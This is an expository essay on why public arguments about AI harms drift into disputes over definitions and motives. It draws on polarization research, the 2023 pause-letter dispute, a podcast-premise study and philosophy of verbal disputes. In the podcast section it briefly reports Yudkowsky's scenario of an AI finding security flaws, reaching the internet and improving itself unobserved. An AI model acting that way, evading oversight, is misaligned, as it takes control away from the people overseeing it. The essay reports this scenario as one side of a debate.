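# Why public arguments about AI harms collapse into disputes over definitions and motives

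## How does an argument about AI harms turn into an argument about words and people?

Public arguments about AI concern harms ranging from lost jobs and biased decisions to the possible extinction of humanity. Many begin with a claim that evidence could support or undermine. Some then collapse, meaning that the parties drift into disputing what a word means, who pays whom, or what kind of person would hold such a view, and never return to the original claim. Philosophers, psychologists and political scientists have studied parts of this process for decades, mostly in disputes unrelated to AI, and researchers have recently begun to measure the AI debate as well.

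### A constructed example

In this invented exchange, Mara draws book covers for a living, and Tom works for a company that sells an image generator, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Mara says illustrators have lost work because of image generators. Her own commissions have halved in two years, and several colleagues tell her the same. Tom answers that advertised jobs for creative workers have gone up, and that publishers may be cutting their budgets for other reasons. So far, they are both still discussing whether illustrators have lost work, and why.

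In the third turn, Mara replies that what the machines produce isn't art anyway. She could have challenged Tom's figure about job adverts, since freelance cover commissions rarely appear as job adverts, but she shifts the argument to the word "art". Tom follows her in the fourth turn, answering that people said the same about photography and that a picture that moves someone is art however it was made. By then, both have stopped discussing the illustrators' work. In the fifth turn, Mara turns to Tom's motive, saying he just wants to sell AI. Tom doesn't answer the accusation in the sixth turn. He shifts the argument to Mara herself by calling her a Luddite, after the textile workers who smashed machinery in the early 1800s.

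In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) studied the question that Mara and Tom left unanswered. They used posts from Pixiv, a large platform for anime- and manga-style art, to examine what happened after a prominent image generator launched. They focused on established creators who did not adopt AI as a main tool. Illustrators in this group posted significantly less after the launch. Comic artists changed less, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the need for a consistent style from one panel to the next. Illustrators also cut back more if they drew characters from franchises where AI pictures had accumulated. This pattern supports Mara's claim, because a general slump in demand for drawings would not obviously spare comics. It doesn't settle the claim, since uploads to a platform are not paid commissions.

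Tom could have cited evidence too. Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that US postings for creative professionals rose between two waves of data six months apart, and described the overall change as "redistribution rather than replacement". Adobe sells AI image tools, so it shares Tom's interest in that conclusion. But Makridis, in *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, also sees creative work being reorganized, with demands on artists' time possibly rising before their pay adjusts. Perhaps creative employment as a whole is holding up while freelance illustrators lose out. Mara and Tom could both have been partly right, but they couldn't find out once they were discussing photography.

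### Claims, premises and cruxes

A claim is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true, in this case that image generators have cost illustrators work. A premise is a statement that the speaker offers, or silently assumes, in support of a conclusion. Mara offered one premise aloud, that her commissions had halved. She assumed another, that the missing commissions had gone to image generators and not to budget cuts. Tom's remark about publishers was aimed at this silent premise, which made the second turn a good one. (Premises differ in kind, since some concern facts and others concern what matters.)

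A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's mind about the main claim. Whether publishers who used to hire illustrators now use generators is plausibly a crux for both Mara and Tom, because a clear yes should move Tom and a clear no should move Mara. If Mara had persuaded Tom in the fourth turn that generated pictures are not art, the number of commissions illustrators get would not have changed. Tom's salary doesn't change that number either, though he may well want to sell AI.

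Whether a dispute over a word or a motive is relevant depends on the main claim. If Mara and Tom had been arguing about whether a generated picture should be eligible for an art prize, the meaning of "art" would have been almost the whole question. If Mara had been relying on Tom's word for the job figures, it would have been fair to bring up his employer. But in this exchange, each dispute replaced a question that was still open.

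### Disliking the other side

By the last two turns, Mara and Tom are disagreeing more about each other than about illustrators. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for dislike and distrust between groups, as distinct from disagreement about issues. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reviews the research on Democrats and Republicans. The standard measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. The average gap grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016 because people cooled towards the other party, not because they became fonder of their own.

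That coolness affects how people weigh information. In an experiment described by Iyengar and colleagues, participants chose which of two high-school students should receive a college scholarship. When the students had similar grades, about 80% of both Democrats and Republicans picked the applicant from their own party. When the other party's applicant had clearly better grades, partisans still chose that applicant no more than 30% of the time.

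Iyengar and colleagues argue that people can dislike the other side without holding extreme opinions, and that this dislike can grow even while differences over policy shrink. Mara and Tom might therefore end their argument more hostile to each other, but disagreeing no more than before about illustrators' jobs. It is uncertain how far the American findings apply to AI. People acquire party loyalties young and seldom change them, and election campaigns keep reviving them, whereas very few people grew up with a position on AI. But the review also cites laboratory work in which people favoured their own group even when they shared only a trivial trait, so people might favour their own camp on AI even if it has little history.

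### The camps

Four broad groups take part in the debate. One worries mainly about existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Another worries mainly about present harms, which AI systems or the AI industry already cause, such as biased decisions, lost work or strain on local power and water. A third group, often called accelerationists, wants faster development. The fourth doubts that AI is as capable as the others think.

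In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the first three camps through one text each. The text on existential risk is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose writers expect a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and want a global "off switch" for its development. The text on acceleration is a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who sees growth as the source of everything good and regulation as an obstacle to it. The text on present harms is from the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose researchers want affected communities to shape technology and hold that not building a system can be the right decision. One text is a small sample of a camp, and people are least likely to hedge in a manifesto. Still, the contrast explains much of why the camps talk past each other. These writers disagree about what a good future would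 be and who should decide on it, as well as about what AI will do.

*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, sorts these groups into three camps and points out that on almost every important question two camps agree against the third, though which two changes with the question. The post mostly includes doubters of AI's abilities among the critics of present harms. The table lists the doubters separately where their position is clear.

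| Question | Tend to answer yes | Tend to answer no |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI pose serious risks that call for more regulation? | Existential-risk camp, present-harms camp | Accelerationists |
| Should existential risk be a major worry now? | Existential-risk camp | Present-harms camp, accelerationists, doubters |
| Could AI match human abilities in general within a few years? | Existential-risk camp, accelerationists | Many in the present-harms camp, doubters |

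The post's main example is the 2023 Munk Debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, but for largely different reasons. LeCun regarded the dangers as technical problems that engineers would solve on the way to great benefits. Mitchell doubted that AI could become an existential threat in the near term and thought job losses and disinformation were more important. The writer found both of them persuasive but could not reconcile their arguments. A listener who expects two sides may easily mistake this sort of alliance for opportunism, even though each speaker is being consistent.

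The map describes positions better than it describes people. One commenter on the post observed that Bengio worries about both existential risk and who holds power over AI, and that the heads of the largest AI companies warn of existential risk while building the technology. The writer later learned that Mitchell accepts that existential risk is possible but gives it a lower priority. Another commenter suggested that people who think AI is neither advancing quickly nor very dangerous have little reason to join the debate, so they may be more common than they appear. AI systems have also become far more capable since 2023, so the last row of the table is the most out of date.

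### From the pause letter to the "AI wars"

The quarrel between the first two camps became public with the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Tegmark heads the institute, a nonprofit. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked whether humanity should let machines spread propaganda, automate away all the jobs and perhaps replace us. They also wanted auditing, liability for harm and watermarks on synthetic media. The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. The first source it cited as evidence of "profound risks" was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models.

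The four researchers whom the letter credited with that paper rejected the letter on 31 March. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the harms that mattered were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, large amounts of synthetic media were spreading, and power was concentrated in a few hands. They asked for rules that would force companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do.

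Evidence could bear on much of the reply by Gebru and colleagues. Their complaint that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, since the letter asked about propaganda and requested watermarks, but they are right that it left out exploited workers and data theft. The reply also shows a likely crux, which is whether attention to future risks takes attention away from present ones. In the same few paragraphs, Gebru and colleagues attributed the letter's priorities to "a dangerous ideology called longtermism" (longtermists hold that the interests of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now) and called AI academics "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". A reader could respond to the claims about harms or to these remarks about ideology and money, and the remarks are easier to quote.

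Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, had already questioned both the letter's wording and whose interests it served. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports her objections that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4" and that the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The objection about wording is serious, because nobody can verify a pause without a threshold. On the objection about interests, Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

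From the start, the coverage labeled people and mentioned their funding. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) appeared on the same day as the reply. In it, one reporter predicted that attempts to ban AI would succeed about as well as the Luddites had. A colleague traced the most extreme warnings to a "well-monied subculture", effective altruism, whose members try to use evidence to work out how to do the most good.

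Two months later, the heads of the laboratories joined in. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, along with more than 350 others, had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics could now question the executives' motives by asking why they would build something they said could kill everyone. By September 2023, *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, had argued that one camp talks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and another of security, and that these words help "decode the motives" behind them. A listener who follows this advice will place a speaker in a camp on hearing "safety", before the speaker has argued for anything. The word was also losing its shared meaning. Axios' *AI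 safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported that everyone claimed to support "AI safety" but meant different things by it.

In September 2026 the news agency AFP wrote a guide to the camps in the AI debate, which the South African broadcaster eNCA carried. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) places "doomers" at one end, accelerationists at the other and large technology companies in a cautious middle. It includes claims about the motives of most of the camps. Opponents call Dario Amodei a hypocrite for warning about AI while running Anthropic, one of the companies that build it. Accelerationists accuse the doomers of being a front for firms that want regulation to crush their rivals, and AFP says the accelerationists make their fortunes from the technology's success. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026), published the same day, describes the same two poles and contrasts Amodei's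 warnings with their dismissal by Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

AFP's guide has no camp for the critics of present harms, who were one of the two sides in the 2023 dispute. Their concerns had not gone away. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a declaration against replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Gebru and colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring similar concerns. While the press was describing a war, the two sides seem to have moved closer, at least on this point.

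A guide to warring camps is poor evidence of whether arguments about AI usually go the way Mara and Tom's did, because a reporter writing one looks for people who are fighting. The answer may depend heavily on where one looks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classed 30.0% of posts as toxic in Reddit communities devoted to the fight over AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. Toxicity is also an imperfect sign that an argument has collapsed, since people can be rude while citing good figures, and Mara was polite when she changed the subject to art.

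## What do the two sides disagree about when they give their reasons?

Mara and Tom stopped giving reasons after two turns, but the scientists, executives and writers interviewed on the Lex Fridman Podcast usually have two to three hours to explain theirs. The September 2026 revision of *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyses what guests said about AI in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Optimists and pessimists about existential risk and jobs disagreed mainly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and less often about which outcomes would be good.

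### Five types of premise

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as a conclusion supported by a chain of premises, which they sort into five types. A definition sets what a word covers, as when Mara says that what machines produce isn't art. A present fact describes how things are or were without explaining why, such as that her commissions have halved. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as that publishers will soon hire no illustrators. A causal premise is a claim that one thing produces, prevents or changes another, such as that publishers commission less because generators are cheaper. A value premise is a claim that something is good or bad. Mara might think that a country without illustrators is worse off, even if its books cost less.

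It is useful to separate these types of disagreement because they are resolved in different ways. People can update a forecast as evidence comes in, and research can narrow a dispute about causes, but more evidence may not help two people who disagree about a definition or a value. Truong and colleagues suggest that people in that position need to translate each other's terms, reframe the issue or negotiate.

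### From interviews to opposed pairs

Truong and colleagues used language models to analyze hundreds of interviews, which were too many to compare by hand. DeepSeek and Claude each did every task separately, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models first summarized what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. They then extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind each one, typically about five. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from 364 guest appearances. The models also labeled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.

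Truong and colleagues chose three topics: existential risk, jobs, and AI's effect on human relationships, where much of the argument is about AI companions. Within each topic, they paired every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one, leaving out pairs from the same person. They then used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement. On existential risk, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%) counted as disagreements.

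For the pairs that passed, the models looked for divergences, or points where the two chains make incompatible claims about the same thing. Some divergences depend on others. If Mara and Tom agreed on whether publishers had switched to generators, they might also agree on whether Mara should retrain. A "root" divergence would remain even if the speakers first settled any of the others, and a pair can have several roots.

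### LeCun against Yampolskiy

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave separate interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast (episodes 416 and 431). LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and that developers can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. According to the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, when Fridman asked him how likely such a system was to destroy civilization within a hundred years, he compared controlling it to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

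The models found seven divergences between the two men, three of them roots:

- **Forecast:** LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge step by step, starting with systems about as smart as a cat, so that developers can add guardrails as they go. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving, start modifying themselves and fall in with malevolent people.
- **Cause:** LeCun thinks that if some AI systems go rogue, people can use good ones against them. Yampolskiy thinks such a defense fails where a single mistake is final.
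- **Present fact:** LeCun says that countermeasures have followed technological breakthroughs throughout history. Yampolskiy says that existential risks, unlike failures of cybersecurity, allow no second chance.

The other four disagreements all depend on the forecast. For example, LeCun compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining it over decades, whereas Yampolskiy compares it to a perpetual motion machine. The models predict that the two would stop arguing about these analogies if they agreed on whether AI will develop gradually enough for safety work to keep up.

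This picture is much clearer than what most listeners would take away from five hours of audio, though parts of it are debatable. The two forecasts don't contradict each other as stated, because progress can be both gradual and continual. The causal and factual roots both depend on Yampolskiy's point about second chances, so a human reader might count them as one.

Truong and colleagues say that Yampolskiy and LeCun do not disagree about values, since both treat extinction as unacceptable. But somebody could agree with Yampolskiy that no complex software will run for a hundred years without a bug and still agree with LeCun that the risk is manageable, which is roughly how people think about aircraft. In that case, the two would partly disagree about how much safety is enough. Yampolskiy would presumably answer that the standard for aircraft doesn't work for a technology whose first serious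 failure kills everyone.

### Which premises cause the trouble

A raw count of root divergences would be misleading, because speakers use some types of premise far more than others. Truong and colleagues calculated the share each type would have if every premise were equally likely to cause a divergence. If two chains contain ten premises in total and four are present facts, the expected share for present facts is 40%. The table gives the average share of root divergences for each type, with the expected share in brackets.

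| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | AI and relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Present fact | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Value | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definition | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, causes and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots. Present facts are the most common premises but produce only half as many roots as expected, partly because speakers include facts that nobody disputes, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, each used many times. After Truong and colleagues accounted for this repetition, the excess of causal roots was still 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9).

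When grouped, the causal arguments show that the existential-risk debate is largely about whether AI is something its makers design or something that emerges in ways they can't foresee. Five optimistic speakers argued that AI won't seek to dominate because it didn't evolve to. Twelve pessimistic speakers argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no place for humans. When compared on the same topic, though, the two sides used much the same mix of premise types.

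In the debate on jobs, only 869 of 2,358 opposed pairs (37%) contradicted each other, and forecasts accounted for nearly half of the root disagreements. The economist Paul Krugman said he did not see robots taking all the jobs. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that software could already replace routine office work, and that losses would be modest for five years before rising quickly. Measurement can address their disagreement about the present, and time will at least partly resolve the one about the future.

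Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio are harder to reconcile. Both expect automation to displace many workers, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread, whether the labor market will correct itself, and whether a change that is good on average but bad for many people counts as an emergency. Two of the four roots of their disagreement concern causes and two concern values, a combination that Truong and colleagues describe as rare in their collection.

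Forecasts and causal claims are hard to separate. Altman's premise that AI will create new jobs is a forecast, and Dalio's premise that the damage won't repair itself without government action is causal, but the models classed their disagreement as causal. Truong and colleagues first attributed the jobs dispute mainly to disagreements about causes, but their revised version puts forecasts first. The two categories taken together are therefore more reliable than the ranking between them.

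In the debate on relationships, only 265 of 1,030 opposed pairs (25.7%) contradict each other. In the rest, the optimist and the pessimist could both be right. For example, a chatbot might comfort lonely people while its maker exploits their attachment. More of the root disagreements are about definitions and values than expected, which would make sense if people were arguing about what a real relationship is. But neither excess is statistically significant, because this debate contains only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. The excess could plausibly be anywhere from about -1 to +17 percentage points for definitions, and from -9 to +17 for values.

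Truong and colleagues illustrate this debate with Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Kuyda said that 80% of conversations with the app make users feel better. Huberman was troubled by AI personas on dating platforms because he values contact with real people, but he didn't dispute figures like hers. The models classed all their differences as disputes about value. The two may not disagree at all, since someone can easily believe both that chatbots relieve loneliness and that human company is better.

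### Premises that nobody says aloud

Speakers left about 40% of their premises about definitions and values unstated. The models reconstructed these premises by identifying what else each argument needed, on the assumption that it was meant to be coherent.

Marc Andreessen's interview shows why the missing premises matter. He said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, which few people would reject. His argument also needs the premise that AI destroying humanity is an extraordinary claim, which he didn't state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects that premise. He described how an AI might find security flaws, reach the internet and improve itself unobserved. The two could argue indefinitely about the maxim, or about whether fears of AI are "science", without reaching the premise they disagree about.

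Similarly, Dalio never said outright that harm to many people calls for emergency action even when the average person gains. A critic who answered him with figures on average gains would be telling him what he already accepts. Dalio might then suspect the critic of not caring about the people who lose out, and the critic might suspect Dalio of ignoring the figures.

Reconstructing unstated premises is risky because several can fill the same gap. A model may supply a sensible one that makes the argument coherent but that the speaker doesn't hold. In a separate project, forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about existential risk spent months mapping where they differed and, reassuringly, found similar sources of disagreement.

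### How far the podcast reaches

These guests were answering a patient host, not each other. LeCun had no opponent to accuse or evade, so his interview can't show whether he would have changed the subject under pressure. Truong and colleagues describe what people disagree about when someone asks for their reasons. A public quarrel between the same people may go quite differently.

Truong and colleagues' five types also include none for claims about motives. If a guest remarked that LeCun's employer profits from optimism, the models would have to classify the remark as a present fact or a cause, or drop it as irrelevant. The study therefore doesn't measure how often such claims appear. It also has no separate type for disputes about what counts as evidence, although one of the two root disagreements between Andreessen and Yudkowsky is whether arguments for existential risk can be tested at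 all. They acknowledge this second gap.

The coding deserves moderate trust. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 reconstructed arguments without reservation, but they compared them with model-written summaries and didn't check the later steps. When looking for divergences, DeepSeek and Claude found the same conflict about 70% of the time and traced it to the same premises in 55% to 60% of cases. Koçak and colleagues found in 2023 that language models tend to attribute conflicts to causal beliefs too readily. Those were older models reading short invented scenarios, but some of the causal excess here could still come from the models' coding. This would not explain the excess of forecasts.

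The choice of podcast matters most for the wider AI debate because critics of present harms are nearly absent from it. Each conclusion could carry up to three topic labels. Of the 3,215 labels, only 50 were for bias and fairness and 18 for environmental and energy costs, compared with 209 for existential risk. Truong and colleagues' findings about optimists and pessimists may therefore not hold for arguments between people who worry about different harms.

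### Are "ethics" and "safety" two sides at all?

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that the familiar split between AI "ethics" and AI "safety" (or "alignment") is a false binary. According to the stereotypes, ethics people worry about present harms, see the causes as social and regard recent progress as hype, while safety people worry about existential risk, see the problem as technical and believe the hype. Few people hold all the views in either stereotype.

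Bristow and colleagues begin by criticizing the labels. They argue that calling bias a "near-term" problem is inaccurate, because bias will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the label can make people who work on it sound short-sighted. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing software doesn't threaten the safety of the people it affects. Using "ethics" for one camp obscures the fact that longtermism, which influences the other camp, is also a position in moral philosophy.

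Their best evidence is that many questions cut across the split. People disagree about whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether AI companies hold too much power, and whether publishing powerful models for anyone to use is dangerous. A person's answer to one of these doesn't reliably predict their answers to the others. Both the political left and the right include people who take uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Both camps also tend to think that technology companies neglect their responsibilities, and they support many of the same policies. Even when they argued over the pause letter, both sides wanted watermarks on synthetic media.

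But Bristow and colleagues also describe real differences between the two sides, so "false" is probably too strong a word for the split. The first is how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers generally think this will become possible if the technology keeps developing, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues trace several other disputes back to this one, including how urgent the problem is and whether those who warn about it are sincere. The link to sincerity is plausible, because a person who thinks a danger is imaginary has to explain why intelligent people keep warning about it, and money or ideology is an easy explanation. They could then accuse those people of bad motives without saying how unlikely they think the danger is.

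The camps also weigh harms differently. Safety researchers mostly aim to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Truong and colleagues found few such disagreements about values over existential risk, but their study included few ethics researchers.

Bristow and colleagues suggest ways to bridge the split. Institutions, for example, could give different departments responsibility for different risks. Their most distinctive suggestion for individuals is to be a "surprising validator", someone who says openly when the other side is right or their own side is wrong. An ethics researcher might admit that some of the excitement about AI is justified, or a safety researcher might criticize colleagues who dismiss concerns about discrimination. This makes it easier for others who thought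 they were alone in their doubts to speak up. Tom could have done this by conceding that freelance illustrators were probably losing work even if creative jobs overall were growing.

They also recommend testing contested claims where possible, and separating a general idea from one group's version of it. Someone can reject longtermism, for example, and still want AI systems to be safe. The advice seems sensible, but it is based on examples and research into other conflicts, not on trials with people arguing about AI. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some references to protect individuals, so readers can't check all their examples of how the camps have treated each other.

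The two fields rarely confront each other in research papers, though papers are only a partial test of how divided the fields are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify about 3,500 papers from the two fields, then checked a subset by hand. Only 32 papers openly confronted the other field, and 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems in depth. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage. But a paper on testing image classifiers may leave out the other field simply because it isn't relevant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the fields share several problems, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

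The two sides don't often work together either. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the fields. But about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used key terms from both fields, so the divide may be less sharp than the collaboration figures suggest.

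The size of the divide also depends on what "safety" means. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares Roytburg and Miller's labels with a narrower classification for 4,317 of the same papers. The labels matched for 81.1% of the papers labeled ethics but only 27.3% of those labeled safety. Most of the remaining "safety" papers were about making systems reliable or machine learning in general. So some of the measured divide may be between ethics researchers and engineers who have never taken a side on extinction risk.

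## When is a dispute over a definition worth having?

Mara and Tom stopped discussing illustrators' jobs when they began to argue about the word "art". But arguments about words aren't always a distraction. What a court counts as "murder" can decide whether someone goes to prison, and what a law counts as "AI" decides which companies have to obey it. Philosophers have developed several ways to tell which disputes over definitions are worth having.

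### Dropping the word

The philosopher William James told a story about a man who walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. Some people argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going round" means passing north, then east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once they separate the two meanings they have nothing left to argue about.

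This was a verbal dispute, one that arises only because the parties use a word differently and ends once they notice. The philosopher David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a test for less obvious cases. The parties first stop using the disputed word and its synonyms. They then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where resolving that disagreement would at least partly settle the original question. If they find one, they can argue about that sentence instead; otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal.

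Suppose two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they may still disagree about whether he was holding the knife, so their dispute is about more than language. But people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet usually agree about its size and orbit, so they may have little else to dispute.

For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers suggests replacing the word with numbered versions, one for each meaning. One person might say that freedom is the ability to do what you want, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of your choices. They can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2. If they agree that the first is somewhat valuable and that the second would be more so, they were only arguing about which one deserves the name. But if one of them thinks that nobody is morally responsible without freedom-2, and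 the other doesn't, they really disagree about responsibility. A dispute over the same sentence can therefore be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another.

### Objections to the test

One objection is that the test discards the original question, because two people could agree about every property of freedom-1 and freedom-2 and still disagree about which of them is freedom. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see what depends on the answer. They may disagree about how English speakers use the word, but linguists can investigate that. He compares this with a dispute about the exact location of a particle, which is normally just as pointless. If the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on the particle's location, people would have to find out where it was. But if someone offered a prize for the right answer about the squirrel, the contestants would only have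 to find out what "going round" means.

A more serious difficulty is that people may have no other words for their disagreement. Two people might agree about an action's consequences and about what everyone intended, but disagree about whether it was right. They can't state that disagreement without "right", "ought" or some other moral word. The test would then seem to class it as verbal, yet few people think that moral disagreements are about vocabulary. Chalmers accepts this exception. He thinks a few concepts, perhaps including moral obligation and consciousness, are so basic that no simpler terms can clarify a dispute about them. He calls these concepts "bedrock". "Car" is clearly not one, and he argues that few concepts are.

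Chalmers admits he has no conclusive argument against critics who think concepts form a web in which none is more basic than the rest. This matters less in practice than in philosophy, because these critics can still use the test to restate an argument in clearer terms.

Applying the test also takes judgment. People who give up the word "planet" may still disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Chalmers doesn't count that as part of the dispute about Pluto, because it bears on Pluto only through the question of how people should use the word. The replacement words may also be just as unclear, and then the parties have to repeat the process.

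### When the word itself is at stake

Chalmers thinks disputes over words are sometimes worth having. Laws, contracts and promises depend on their wording, and a word such as "torture" or "terrorism" changes how people feel about whatever it describes.

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) examines disputes over how people ought to use a word, which it calls metalinguistic negotiations. In one example, Oscar and Callie are cooking chili together, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't spicy at all. Both have tasted it, so neither is telling the other anything new about the chili. They are negotiating how hot a dish has to be to count as "spicy", and they care because cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone in the kitchen calls the dish spicy.

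The same thing happens when more is at stake. Plunkett and Sundell imagine two people arguing about whether waterboarding is torture. One follows the United Nations, which defines torture as inflicting severe suffering to get information or to punish. The other follows the US Justice Department's former practice of reserving the word for pain on the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Both could be right by their own definitions. But each also implies that their definition is the right one for deciding how to treat prisoners, and those claims conflict.

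If these two people gave up the word "torture", they would probably still disagree about whether interrogators may waterboard prisoners. Their dispute is therefore real according to both the test and the theory of negotiation, which differ mainly on what to do next. Two friends would do better to discuss waterboarding directly, but a judge can't do that, because the law already contains the word. People have to argue about a word when some rule, prize or decision already depends on it, and can usually drop it otherwise.

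Other philosophers doubt that this theory explains as much as it is meant to. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that people can have a genuine dispute about values without negotiating over a word, and vice versa. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values are negotiations over words, but thinks that Plunkett and Sundell get the order of justification backwards when they base the best use of a word on its existing social role. These objections are reasons not to assume that everyone who argues about a word is arguing about something deeper, but they don't make it less important how a statute defines torture.

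### Words as prizes

In a 1938 essay reprinted in *Facts and Values*, the philosopher Charles Stevenson described how people change each other's attitudes with persuasive definitions, which give a word a new meaning so that its praise or blame carries over to new things. In his first example, listeners admire "culture", by which they mean wide reading and familiarity with the arts. A speaker tells them that real culture is imaginative sensitivity. If they accept this, they will admire sensitive people more and well-read people less, although the speaker has given them no reason to do either.

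Stevenson compares such words to prizes that people award to whatever qualities they prefer. People who use the adjectives "real" and "true" are often awarding one. Nineteenth-century critics who said that Alexander Pope was "not a poet" were withholding the prize. Stevenson thinks it would have been foolish to dismiss this as a mere matter of definition, because the critics were trying to stop people from reading Pope with respect. To decide whether to go along with them, readers needed to know Pope's poems and their own minds.

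In *Persuasive Definition*, Aberdein (1998) calls persuasive definition a suspect form of moral argument and asks when it is illegitimate. Stevenson was more tolerant, and thought the critics who said Pope was not a poet may also have been pointing out a real difference between Pope and Shakespeare that readers had overlooked. The problem arises when a speaker presents a plea as a logical argument. A listener can separate the two by accepting the distinction and asking why the praise should go with it.

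Some words may never get a settled definition. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasts the claim that a picture is painted in oils with the claim that it is a work of art. People who disagree about the first claim agree on what would make it true, but people who disagree about the second often don't, and they go on disagreeing for generations.

To explain this, Gallie imagines a sport a little like skittles, without points, judges or a final. One team relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Each has supporters who call it "the champions", meaning that it plays the game best. They have good evidence from how their team bowls, and they sometimes win over a neutral spectator, but they can't prove their claim to the supporters of other teams. To call a team "the champions" is to praise an achievement with several parts, which people can reasonably rank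 differently. Nobody can say in advance what will count as playing well in new conditions. Each side also knows that the others use the word differently.

Gallie argues that the speed bowlers and the spin bowlers are competing for the same title if they all learned the game from the same model, such as an earlier team whose play everyone admires but for different qualities. Without a shared model, a skeptic may be right that they are playing different games under one name, and the dispute may be only a confusion.

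Gallie also noticed that when a dispute like this drags on, people tend to treat the other side's arguments as rationalizations of its interests or tastes. He wanted to show that they needn't be. Mara could believe Tom calls the pictures art because he sells the program that makes them, when his reason is that he ranks the qualities of a good picture differently than she does.

### Is AI-generated art really art?

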